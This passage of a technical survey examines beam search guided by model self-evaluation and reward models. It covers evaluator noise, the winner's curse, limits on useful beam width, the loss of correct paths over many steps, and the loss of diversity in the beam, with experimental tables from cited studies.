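Reading a solution more than once helped a great deal. Three samples of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored at most 69.3 separately. When Wang and colleagues had the samples debate the steps they had flagged, their score rose to 82.3. Most of the benefit came from pooling the flagged steps, because each sample caught errors the others missed. A majority vote did much worse, finding only 38 to 63% of the errors, because the judges seldom agreed on the exact step.

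This suggests that models miss many errors in long solutions at random, so more samples can catch them. But other models wrote most of these solutions. When a model checks its own work, shared blind spots probably account for more of the missed errors, so extra samples would help less.

Pooling judgements can also make an evaluator too strict. Wang and colleagues had a jury of open models check 1,920 solutions that another open model, Nemotron 3 Super, had produced for competition problems. The jury found at least one defect in 97% of the solutions with wrong answers, but also in 33% of those with right answers. Some of the right answers may have come from flawed reasoning, but a search that dropped every solution with a flagged defect would still have lost a third of those with right answers.

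Whether evaluators now meet the 90% threshold depends on the problem. GPT-4-Turbo met it in 2024 for school-level mathematics, when judging complete programs written by another model. On olympiad solutions, GPT-5.4 comes close but falls short by the rough conversion above, and newer models may well do better. None of these studies measured how accurately a recent model ranks its own unfinished solutions during a search. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that it would judge its own work less accurately than work from another model family. The judges in Wang and colleagues' tests also saw whole solutions, including later steps that might expose an earlier mistake. A beam search has to choose which partial solutions to keep before those steps are written.

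Designers can try to make self-evaluation more reliable. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) addresses the tendency of models to give mediocre steps high scores. Its evaluator estimates how much the latest step has added, Δ, and the program adds this to the value of the previous state:

*V*(new state) = Φ(*V*(previous state) + Δ),

where Φ keeps the result within a fixed range. If the value does not rise, the search tries other steps instead of going deeper. An inflated score for the previous state still carries over to everything that follows from it, though.

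Another option is to train the model to judge its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after this training. They also got better at judging other models' solutions and at correcting errors in their own reasoning as they wrote.

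## Beam width and the errors that selection magnifies

A model that has learned to judge its own work better still makes some errors, and these matter more as the search compares more states. A larger pool is more likely to contain both a good state and a bad one that the evaluator overrates.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose an evaluator scores ten partial solutions that all deserve a 5, and each score contains a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores averages 6.5, because it goes to the solution with the largest positive error. With 100 such solutions, the highest score averages 7.5, although the solutions are no better.

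Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest of several estimates of an item's value tends to be too high, so the winning bidder overpays. In a search, an inflated score causes errors when it ranks a wrong state above a right one. On a hard problem, most candidates are wrong, so most overestimates are of wrong candidates.

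### The largest useful pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn this into a limit on beam width. They write the score of candidate *i* as

*R*ᵢ = *μ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ,

where *μ*ᵢ is its true quality and *ε*ᵢ is noise. The noise is independent for each candidate and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The pool holds *n* candidates. One is right and has quality *μ*c, and the other *n* − 1 are wrong and all have quality *μ*w. The gap between them is Δ = *μ*c − *μ*w.

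The right candidate gets a single draw of noise, so its expected score is *μ*c. The best wrong candidate gets the luckiest of *n* − 1 draws. The chance that one draw exceeds *t* standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−*t*²/2), so among *n* − 1 draws about one will exceed *t* when (*n* − 1) · exp(−*t*²/2) = 1. Solving for *t* gives √(2 ln(*n* − 1)), and the expected score of the best wrong candidate is therefore about

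*μ*w + *σ*√(2 ln(*n* − 1)).

The right candidate stays ahead on average as long as Δ > *σ*√(2 ln(*n* − 1)). Squaring both sides, dividing by 2*σ*² and taking exponentials gives

*n* < 1 + exp(Δ² / 2*σ*²).

Dalal and colleagues call the right-hand side the maximum useful pool. In their experiments, the number of candidates per kept state equals the beam width (*k* = *b*), so the pool has *b*² candidates and the largest useful width is the square root of that maximum, rounded down.

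| Δ/*σ* | Largest useful pool | Width when *k* = *b* | Pool limit with the exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | about 28 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | over 400 |

The last column is there because the square-root formula is accurate only for very large pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives an inflation of 2.33*σ*, while the true average is 1.74*σ*. The paper also gives a more exact expression, which yields 1.77*σ*, but derives its limit from the square-root formula. The limit is therefore several times too strict even under the paper's own assumptions.

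The limit grows very fast as the evaluator improves. If a model's errors are independent from one call to the next, averaging four verdicts halves *σ*, which would raise Δ/*σ* from 1 to 2 and the formula's limit from 2.6 candidates to 8.4.

### One search, two scorers

Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including maths, medicine and logic. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at beam widths from 1 to 4. Each step was a paragraph of reasoning. At width 1, the model wrote a single chain with no selection.

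One scorer was the model's own perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, averaged over the tokens. The search kept the chains with the lowest perplexity. The other scorer, a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, estimated the probability that the latest step was correct. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Scorer | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 3 | *b* = 4 |
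|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, Qwen stayed flat, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9. With the trained scorer, all three models gained 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are less certain than the gains. Llama's result at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points, and its loss is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the runs at the two widths as independent. Some of that error comes from differences between subjects, which a paired comparison would remove.

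The experiment shows that whether a wider beam helps can depend on the scorer. It doesn't test the formula, because nobody measured Δ or *σ* for either scorer. Dalal and colleagues infer a largest useful width of 1 for perplexity, and of at least 4 for the trained scorer, from the same results the formula is supposed to explain.

They also did not test a model prompted to judge its own steps. Text probability can work as a score. When Xie and colleagues used it alone to guide the search, Codex improved by 5.1 points on GSM8K. But Codex was writing short programs, and Xie and colleagues did not average the score over tokens. Either difference could explain why their result was different.

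Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions, where accuracy was 63.0% at width 1 and 59.7% at width 4. On one question, a chain leading to the wrong answer outscored a chain leading to the right one by 0.009, with scores around −3. The top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. They also collected 25 questions that the single chain got right and the wide search got wrong, and found that the wrong chain consistently had the better score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search that selects for high scores will return high-scoring chains whether they are right or wrong, and these questions were picked because the search had failed on them.

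### When a larger pool does harm

The formula marks the point where the best wrong candidate catches up with the right one on average. A search can pass that point and still do better than no search. Under the same assumptions, with one right candidate and equal, independent noise, the chance that the right candidate gets the top score is:

| Pool *n* | Random pick | Δ/*σ* = 1 | Δ/*σ* = 2 | Δ/*σ* = 3 |
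|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 82% | 96% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 59% | 87% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 68% |

For any Δ above zero, the right candidate wins more often than it would in a random draw from the same pool. With Δ/*σ* = 1 and 16 candidates, far beyond the formula's limit of 2.6, it wins about four times as often. The paper also proves an upper bound on the chance that a wrong candidate wins, but the bound is loose. At Δ/*σ* = 3 and *n* = 16, it is 57% even with the more exact inflation, while the true rate is 13%.

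The percentages in each column fall because of the assumption that a pool of any size contains one right candidate. A proposer that is right a quarter of the time produces about four right candidates in a pool of 16, and the evaluator's errors can raise their scores too. For that proposer, with Δ/*σ* = 1, the top-scoring candidate is right 25% of the time in a pool of one, 45% in a pool of four, 64% in a pool of 16 and 80% in a pool of 100. The gains eventually shrink as the pool grows, but a larger pool never lowers this percentage.

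Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the true quality of the best-of-N winner never falls as *N* grows if the errors are normal, independent and equally large for all candidates. So under the assumptions that Dalal and colleagues make, gains fade, and a loss requires errors of another kind. Gui and colleagues show that if very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a high score eventually reflects luck more than quality, and the winner ends up no better than a random pick. If the errors are normal but larger for bad answers than for good ones, the winner can end up worse than a random pick.

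An invented evaluator shows how this happens. Half of the proposer's steps are right, and the evaluator gives each of them 0.8. It gives most wrong steps 0.3, but one wrong step in twenty contains a fluent mistake that it scores at 0.95. In a comparison of one right and one wrong step, this evaluator is correct 95% of the time, which is better than almost every real evaluator that Chen and colleagues measured. The chance that the top-scoring step is right depends on the pool:

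| Pool size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top step is right | 50% | 73% | 85% | 81% | 67% | 44% | 20% |

With up to four candidates, the search benefits mostly from having a correct step to choose. Beyond four, the pool is increasingly likely to contain a fluent mistake, and a single one can receive the highest score. The evaluator's average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because selection depends on the highest scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time.

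Increasing the pool size *n* brings in more overrated candidates, while increasing the beam width *b* makes them less likely to push out every right step. If the search keeps eight of the 64 steps instead of one, all the right steps drop out only if there are at least eight fluent mistakes, which happens less than once in a thousand rounds. Dalal and colleagues raised *b* and *n* together, so their results can't separate the two effects. A wider beam offers this protection only during the search. If the program then returns the highest-scoring survivor, it will still choose a fluent mistake that has stayed in the beam.

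Real evaluators make errors that depend on the candidate. Song, Ma and colleagues found in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) that process reward models score unreliably on reasoning that differs from their training data. Similarly, a model that judges its own steps tends to approve mistakes it would make itself. The problem also occurs in models that choose actions from images and instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that larger pools increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores. Choosing randomly among the high scorers, with higher scores more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

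Selection seems rarely to make results worse than no selection, at least with trained scorers that judge complete answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 such scorers on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six were on a set of programming problems. One scorer, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates, and its results were 5.9 points lower with 32. With three others, any selection made results worse, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

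### Falling behind plain sampling

A search can also lose its advantage without getting worse, if a simpler method improves faster. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling complete solutions independently, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They scored steps with a separately trained model, either an outcome value model, which predicted the chance that a partial solution would lead to a right answer, or a process reward model. The search proposed eight steps from each kept state, at widths up to 32. Because a search of width *b* ends with *b* solutions, Yu and colleagues compared it with *b* independent samples and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right solution.

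Search was clearly ahead at a width of 1 and behind at 32 in all these settings. On GSM8K it ended about 10 points behind sampling with the value model and about 5 points behind with the process reward model. On MATH the gaps were about 20 and nearly 30 points. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, give exact figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K with a value model:

| Solutions | Independent sampling | Beam search |
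|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% |

Beam search still improved with every increase in width. It lost its lead because sampling improved more, even though the search generated about eight times as many candidate steps for each solution it kept.

Search's coverage fell furthest below sampling's on the problems where search should be most useful. The next table gives the difference (search minus sampling) in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, by difficulty level.

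| Scorer | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data, the value model's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. This fits the idea that evaluators make the most mistakes on unfamiliar reasoning.

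To find out why searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates had failed, they completed each candidate several times and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of the failures, the pool had contained viable candidates at some step and the value model had kept none of them. In the rest, the proposer had failed to produce one. Enlarging the pool while keeping the width at 8 brought no improvement and sometimes lowered coverage, as would be expected if overrated candidates were displacing viable ones.

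Choosing the survivors partly at random made a viable state more likely to stay in the beam, by about 2 points on GSM8K and up to 12 on problems of a difficulty the scorer had not trained on. If the scorer's errors were equal and independent, and the candidates' prospects were unrelated, it would always be best to keep the highest-scoring candidates. Since randomness helped, either the scorer was overrating certain kinds of wrong step, or the top candidates tended to fail together because they were similar.

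Coverage favours sampling because a method gets credit for any right answer among its solutions, as if a perfect checker made the final choice. That is realistic when a program can test the answers, but a user who needs one answer from the model alone may still do better with search. Dalal and colleagues compared beam search with a single chain, which is why a trained scorer can look good in their study and poor in this one.

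### Where a wider beam helped

In the Game of 24, widening GPT-4's beam from 1 to 5 raised success from 45% to 74%. Other studies also found gains, mostly at small widths:

| Study | Scorer | Effect of width |
|---|---|---|
| *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) | Plug-in predictor | 34.0% at *b* = 1 and 46.0% at *b* = 3 on a set of logic puzzles about board games |
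| *ThoughtProbe* (2025) | Classifier that reads the model's internal activations | Accuracy on GSM8K rose with width and began to level off around *b* = 4 |
| *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) | The model's log-probability plus its own yes-or-no check of each step | *b* = 3 worked best within a fixed number of model calls |

The scorer in the last row is the closest to self-evaluation. With this scorer, the search used its calls less efficiently when the beam was wider, but that doesn't mean the extra states misled the search.

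Xie and colleagues used Llama-2 13B as both proposer and evaluator and found that accuracy on GSM8K rose as the beam widened. At a width of 10, a majority vote over the chains in the final beam was 42.8% accurate, compared with 35.7% for a single chain. Much of the benefit of a wide beam therefore came from the vote. A vote does not depend on which chain scores highest, so one overrated chain has little influence on it.

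Of these studies of self-evaluation, *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used the largest pool of candidates, all of them complete answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem, checked each solution many times, and compared the best ones in pairs. On AIME, a mathematics competition, this method solved 8 of 15 problems, compared with 4 for a majority vote over the same number of solutions and 1 for a single attempt. On a set of 140 reasoning questions, self-checking solved 97 and the vote solved 75.

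Zhao and colleagues found that the verifier did better with more solutions to tell apart, even when they counted only questions for which at least one solution was right. They had expected it to do worse. They attribute the result to a larger pool being more likely to include a right solution that is also clearly written, and so easier to verify. In one AIME problem, only one of 200 solutions had the right answer. Its average score was 0.98, while the most common wrong answer, which appeared 124 times, scored 0.36. In the formula, Δ grows with the pool because the best right candidate gets better, and averaging many checks keeps *σ* small. Partial solutions offer less to check, so a search over steps may not benefit in the same way.

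### Choosing a width from a pilot run

A designer cannot read Δ and *σ* off a model, so has to find the right width by experiment. The experiment needs problems with known answers that resemble the ones the search will be used on. Dalal and colleagues suggest trying widths of 1 and 2 first, and going no wider if 2 brings no improvement. Their search makes no selection at width 1, so a faithful version of this test compares width 2 with a single chain generated without search.

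If a width of 2 helps, the designer can try 4 and 8 with the same *k* and stop when accuracy stops rising. This is safe if accuracy has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as *N* grows or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues make the condition more precise by showing that quality cannot change direction more often as *N* grows than it does as the score rises. Neither proof covers a search with many rounds, where errors can accumulate, so it is worth testing one width beyond the apparent peak.

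Small pilots are noisy, and comparing the two widths problem by problem uses their data better than comparing two percentages. Suppose that on 200 problems, a beam of 4 solves 18 that a beam of 2 missed and misses 8 that a beam of 2 solved. The gain is 5 points, but if the widths were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. A designer who tries many widths should also pick the best one on half of the problems and measure its accuracy on the other half, because the highest accuracy in a pilot is inflated by selection, just as the top score in a pool is.

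If the states in the top eighth of a pilot's scores lead to right answers less often than the average state, a larger pool will probably do harm. In Gui and colleagues' tests, this check predicted very well where a cap on the pool would help, though the scorer's overall accuracy at ranking answers did about as well. Both measures require known answers. When the answers aren't known, Dalal and colleagues suggest looking at the margin between the top two scores, since many near-ties may mean that the evaluator can't tell the candidates apart. However, near-ties also occur when the top two candidates are both right or are the same step in different words. Gui and colleagues found that the spread among the top scores, which also doesn't require known answers, was a poor predictor.

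When the search fails on a pilot problem, the designer can check the pools as Yu and colleagues did, by completing each candidate several times (they used 4 completions on GSM8K and 16 on MATH). If no candidate was viable, the search needs more or better proposals, so *k* should go up. If the search dropped viable candidates, raising *k* adds more candidates that could outrank them. It is better to raise *b* and lower *k*, keeping the pool the same size, or to improve the evaluator. The resulting width holds only for the pool sizes in the pilot, because a rare kind of overrated step may not appear among 30 candidates but still win regularly among 300.

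## Search depth and the loss of correct paths

The beam must be wide enough to keep a correct path through every round of pruning. Keeping a state that can't lead to a right answer wastes a place in the beam and the computation spent on extending it, but dropping the last viable state is much worse because every later candidate then extends a state that can't lead to a right answer. The program gets no signal that this has happened, so it keeps proposing and scoring steps until it returns a wrong answer.

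### Survival from round to round

Let *q* be the chance that a beam with at least one viable state still has one after the next round. If *q* is the same in every round, the chance of still having a viable state after *T* rounds is *q*ᵀ, the same formula as for a single reasoning chain in which errors are never repaired. With *q* = 0.95, the chance is 86% after 3 rounds, 60% after 10 and 36% after 20. For a 90% chance after 20 rounds, *q* would have to be about 0.995.

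The value of *q* depends on how many viable states are in the pool. Suppose the search drops each one with probability 0.3, independently of the others:

| Viable states in each pool | *q* | Chance of a viable state after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 91% | 39% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 76% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 92% |

A wider beam makes the search less likely to drop any particular viable state and leaves more viable states to extend in the next round. The pool also contains more viable states when a problem has several routes to the answer. In the searches that Yu and colleagues examined, when a trained value model dropped every viable candidate in a round, there were usually few to begin with.

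These gains shrink if the evaluator makes the same error on several states at once. If it rejects an entire approach in 5% of rounds, it removes every viable state that uses that approach in those rounds. When those are the only viable states, *q* can't exceed 0.95, however many there are.

The formula can also underestimate how many searches keep a viable state, because *q* differs between problems. If *q* is 1 on half of the problems and 0.9 on the other half, 56% of searches still have a viable state after 20 rounds, but the formula gives 36% when applied to the average *q* of 0.95.

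### Why early states are hard to judge

After the first step of a long proof, most of the argument is still missing, so the evaluator has to predict how the proposer will continue. Near the end, most of the argument is available to check, so the evaluation depends less on prediction.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the correlation between a state's score and the correctness of the final answer, using a separately trained process reward model on 23 sets of maths problems. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. They describe this as reliability falling with "reasoning depth", but they measured distance from the end, so early states had the least reliable scores.

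Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect evaluator. If every opening had a 50% chance of success, a perfect evaluator would give them all the same score, and that score could not predict which ones would succeed. Also, only long solutions have a state ten steps before the end, and these probably come from harder problems.

Cinquin and colleagues then compared several searches, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the proposer:

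| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions, by final score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, *b* = 4, *k* = 6 | 71.8% |
| Beam search, *b* = 1, *k* = 6 | 71.6% |
| Beam search, *b* = 1, *k* = 20 | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

The difference between best-of-8 and the wider beam search was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows no benefit from pruning early, but it doesn't show clear harm either. At least one of the eight complete solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, so the proposer was not the only limit. With a beam of 1, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 also didn't help. The study covers only one pairing of proposer and scorer.

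### How the risk adds up with depth

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove lower limits on how often such a search fails. They write about process reward models, but the mathematics applies to any evaluator that meets their assumptions. The score of a state in round *t* is

score = *V* + *β* + *ε*,

where *V* is the state's true value, *β* is a fixed bias of limited size, and *ε* is independent, normally distributed noise, as in the model of Dalal and colleagues, with standard deviation *σ*ₜ. Joo and Klabjan assume that neither *σ*ₜ nor the limit on the bias ever grows from one round to the next, because later states are easier to judge.

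Their first theorem covers a beam of 1. Suppose the pool contains *v* viable states and *w* non-viable ones, and let Γ be the largest lead, before noise, that any viable state has over any non-viable one. Now choose any number *λ*. If the noise of every viable state is at most *λ*, and at least one non-viable state has noise above Γ + *λ*, then a non-viable state gets the highest score. Since the noise is independent, the search picks a non-viable state with a probability of at least

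Φ(*λ*/*σ*)ᵛ · [1 − Φ((Γ + *λ*)/*σ*)ʷ],

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This holds for every *λ*, so the best bound comes from the *λ* that makes the expression largest. A weak proposer makes matters worse on both counts, because it supplies fewer viable states and more non-viable ones that might get a lucky score.

For a beam of width *b*, at least *b* non-viable states have to outscore every viable one, so the term in square brackets becomes the chance that at least *b* of the *w* noise values exceed Γ + *λ*. Take a pool of 16 with one viable state that leads all the others by 2*σ*. The table compares the theorem's lower limit with the exact rate under the same assumptions:

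| Beam width | Lower limit on losing the viable state | Exact rate | Survival over 10 such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 41% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 5% | 11% | 30% |

Widening the beam from 1 to 4 cuts the risk of losing the viable state in each round by almost three quarters, but the search still usually loses it at some point in ten rounds.

A second theorem also accounts for the proposer. If each of *N* candidates is viable with probability *p*, the chance that none is viable is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The theorem adds to this the risk of a wrong selection, averaged over the possible numbers of viable candidates. The chance of staying viable to the end is therefore at most the expected product of (1 − *δ*ₜ) over all rounds, where *δ*ₜ is the minimum risk in round *t*.

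This product keeps falling even if each round is safer than the last. Suppose the risk of losing every viable state is 10% in the first round and shrinks by a tenth each round, reaching 1.4% by round 20. The chance that a viable state has survived is then 65% after 5 rounds, 51% after 10 and 40% after 20. If the risk kept shrinking at this rate, that chance would level off at about 36%.

According to the paper's abstract, non-viable states become more likely to receive inflated scores as depth increases. The proofs instead show that the risk adds up over the whole path, even though the noise in each score is assumed never to increase.

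The theorems also assume that a state is either viable or not. That suits the Game of 24, where a bad move can't be undone. In free text, a model can write that its last step was wrong and start again, so nearly every state is viable in the strict sense, although recovery may be unlikely. Where many paths lead to the right answer, losing some of them does little harm. Joo and Klabjan added noise to the scores in an ordinary beam search on 100 competition problems, and even a noise level they call extreme reduced its accuracy by only about a sixth.

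### Wrong pruning in crosswords

The clearest example of an evaluator pruning correct paths comes from the crosswords in Tree of Thoughts, where GPT-4 judged its own partial solutions. The search was depth-first, but like beam search, it never returned to a branch it had pruned.

Yao and colleagues used 20 five-by-five crosswords, each with ten clues. Each step filled in one word, and later steps could not change letters already in the grid. At each state, GPT-4 judged whether every remaining clue could still have an answer that fitted the letters. If it called any clue "impossible", the program pruned the state and backtracked. The search stopped after 100 steps and returned the deepest state it had explored.

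| Version | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Full search, with the best state chosen using the answers | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| No pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| No backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

GPT-4 sometimes called a word impossible even though the whole grid was correct. Small crosswords often need obsolete words, and GPT-4 mistook one of them, "agend" (an obsolete form of "agendum"), for a misspelling of "agenda".

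The pruning rule also magnified small errors. If an evaluator has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each clue, independently of the others, it prunes 22% of correct states with eight clues left.

Without pruning, the search reached correct solutions to 4 of the 20 puzzles but returned only one as its final answer. The search with pruning failed to solve three of those four within 100 steps. But pruning helped overall, raising the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%, because it kept the search from using its 100 steps on grids that could not lead to a solution.

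In the version without backtracking, the program kept filling in the most promising word for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words. Yao and colleagues compare this to a beam of 1. The share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%, which suggests that backtracking matters a great deal, although this version also had a different step limit and allowed overwriting. With only 20 puzzles, the differences in puzzles solved are much less certain than those in words.

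### Why longer problems can still benefit more

If a search has more chances to lose the right path on longer problems, it might seem that it should help less there. Xie and colleagues found the opposite when Codex evaluated its own steps. They grouped problems by the number of steps in the reasoning chain:

| Problems | Steps | Without search | With search | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
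|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Under 7 | 85.8% | 91.3% | +5.5 | 39% |
| GSM8K | 7 or 8 | 74.8% | 82.6% | +7.8 | 31% |
| GSM8K | 9 or more | 72.9% | 82.6% | +9.8 | 36% |
| StrategyQA | Under 4 | 84.6% | 84.9% | +0.3 | 2% |
| StrategyQA | 4 | 78.6% | 79.1% | +0.5 | 2% |
| StrategyQA | 5 or more | 68.4% | 71.8% | +3.4 | 11% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that checking each step stops errors from accumulating, which matters more in longer chains. The last column, calculated from their figures, suggests a simpler explanation for GSM8K. The search removed roughly a third of the errors at every length, and longer problems had more errors to remove.

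Some of the gain may also come from voting. The search averaged 85.5% across the three GSM8K groups, which matches the paper's result for a majority vote over many searched chains. The paper reports 80.2% for a single searched chain.

A search can lose more paths as problems get longer and still gain on a single chain, because the single chain deteriorates faster. Suppose a chain stays on a correct path with probability 0.95 at each step, and a search raises this to 0.97:

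| Steps | Single chain | Search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 91% | 6 |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | 14 |
| 20 | 36% | 54% | 19 |
| 50 | 8% | 22% | 14 |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 4 |

The search's own success rate falls as chains get longer, but its advantage over a single chain grows until about 25 steps. The GSM8K chains were short enough to be in the range where such an advantage is still growing. Cinquin and colleagues compared search with best-of-8, which is harder to beat than a single chain.

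*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) proves a related result for beam search over tokens, with the model's own text probability as the score. A model that picks the right token 80% of the time writes a fully correct 30-token text about once in 800 attempts, and the odds worsen exponentially with length. With the paper's version of beam search, which discards continuations the model rarely samples, the number of samples needed to keep the correct text in the beam grows only polynomially with length.

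This guarantee rests on the strong assumption that, at every point, the right text so far is more probable than any other text of the same length, by a fixed average margin per token. He and colleagues construct a case where this assumption doesn't hold and a beam of 1 loses the best answer at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws. The assumption fails whenever the right answer starts with an unlikely step, and a filter that removes rare continuations could easily discard a word like "agend".

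### Ways to avoid or undo a wrong pruning

**Delayed scoring.** Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a mistake only one step later. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which the task is to write a string of 0s and 1s, and each 1 earns a reward. The score reflects every digit except the newest, so a new 0 and a new 1 get the same score, and a method that commits to each digit immediately has to guess.

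A beam search could keep both digits for another round and use the next score to choose between them. But with four candidates per state, keeping every option takes 4 places in the beam to delay the choice by one step, 16 for two steps and 64 for three.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk instead. At each point, the program either adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the proposer and the score. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, the match between the outputs and a target distribution does not get worse as the text gets longer. This doesn't directly give a rate of correct answers.

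Erasing a single step may not be enough to recover from a mistake. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) reports an experiment on texts that had led a language model to make a mistake at the next token. Continuing from the same point gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Going back one token first raised this to 37%, four tokens to 59%, and eight tokens to 79%. So in many cases the problem had started several tokens before the visible mistake.

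The program can look ahead by finishing each partial solution and scoring the result, as in the tree search of Chen and colleagues. Yu and colleagues tried this with one completion per candidate, using the same value model to score it. Compared with scoring the partial solutions, this raised the search's chance of keeping a viable state by 1.8 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH, and 2.5 to 6.0 on difficulty levels missing from the training data. Their partly random selection worked at least as well and required no extra text. A single completion is a noisy test because a state with an even chance of success fails it half the time.

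The Monte Carlo tree search that Cinquin and colleagues tested also used only the scores of finished solutions. It had the best average rank of their tree searches, but its mean accuracy was slightly lower than beam search's, and it generated more than four times as much text.

**Storing dropped states.** The program can store the states that just miss a place in the beam and return to them if the beam fails. Storing text takes little memory, but the program needs a way to detect that the beam has failed. A label such as "impossible" can provide that signal, but votes can't, because they only compare states with one another. Joo and Klabjan try to prevent such failures earlier by keeping states that differ from one another, so that one shared misjudgement is less likely to fill the whole beam.

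**Best-first search** keeps every state and always extends the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree. It never permanently discards a path, yet it did far worse than beam search in tests by Cinquin and colleagues, with an accuracy of 46.0%. It reached a finished solution only 53% of the time, probably because it compares early states with late ones and can keep returning to an overrated early state.

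Cinquin and colleagues also tried a version meant to favour deeper states, and it reached 48.1%. But the formula as printed multiplies each score by the number of levels remaining, which would favour shallow states. Beam search avoids favouring either because every round moves all its states forward by one step. A search with a small reserve would keep that advantage if it went back to the reserve only when the whole beam had failed.

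## Why beams lose diversity, and how to preserve it

A beam protects a search against wrong pruning only if its states differ enough that one mistake doesn't affect them all. Plain beam search does nothing to keep them different, and after a few rounds every survivor may descend from the same early step.

### How one early step takes over

Suppose a beam of 2 holds two openings to a word problem. Opening A sets up an equation and scores 0.80. Opening B works backwards from the final amount and scores 0.76. The model proposes three next steps from each:

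| Candidate | Parent | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.82 | Yes |
| A2 | A | 0.81 | Yes |
| A3 | A | 0.78 | No |
| B1 | B | 0.77 | No |
| B2 | B | 0.75 | No |
| B3 | B | 0.73 | No |

Siblings share everything except their last step, so they tend to get similar scores. B was only 0.04 behind A, but all three of its continuations inherit that deficit, so the search drops them and every later candidate builds on A.

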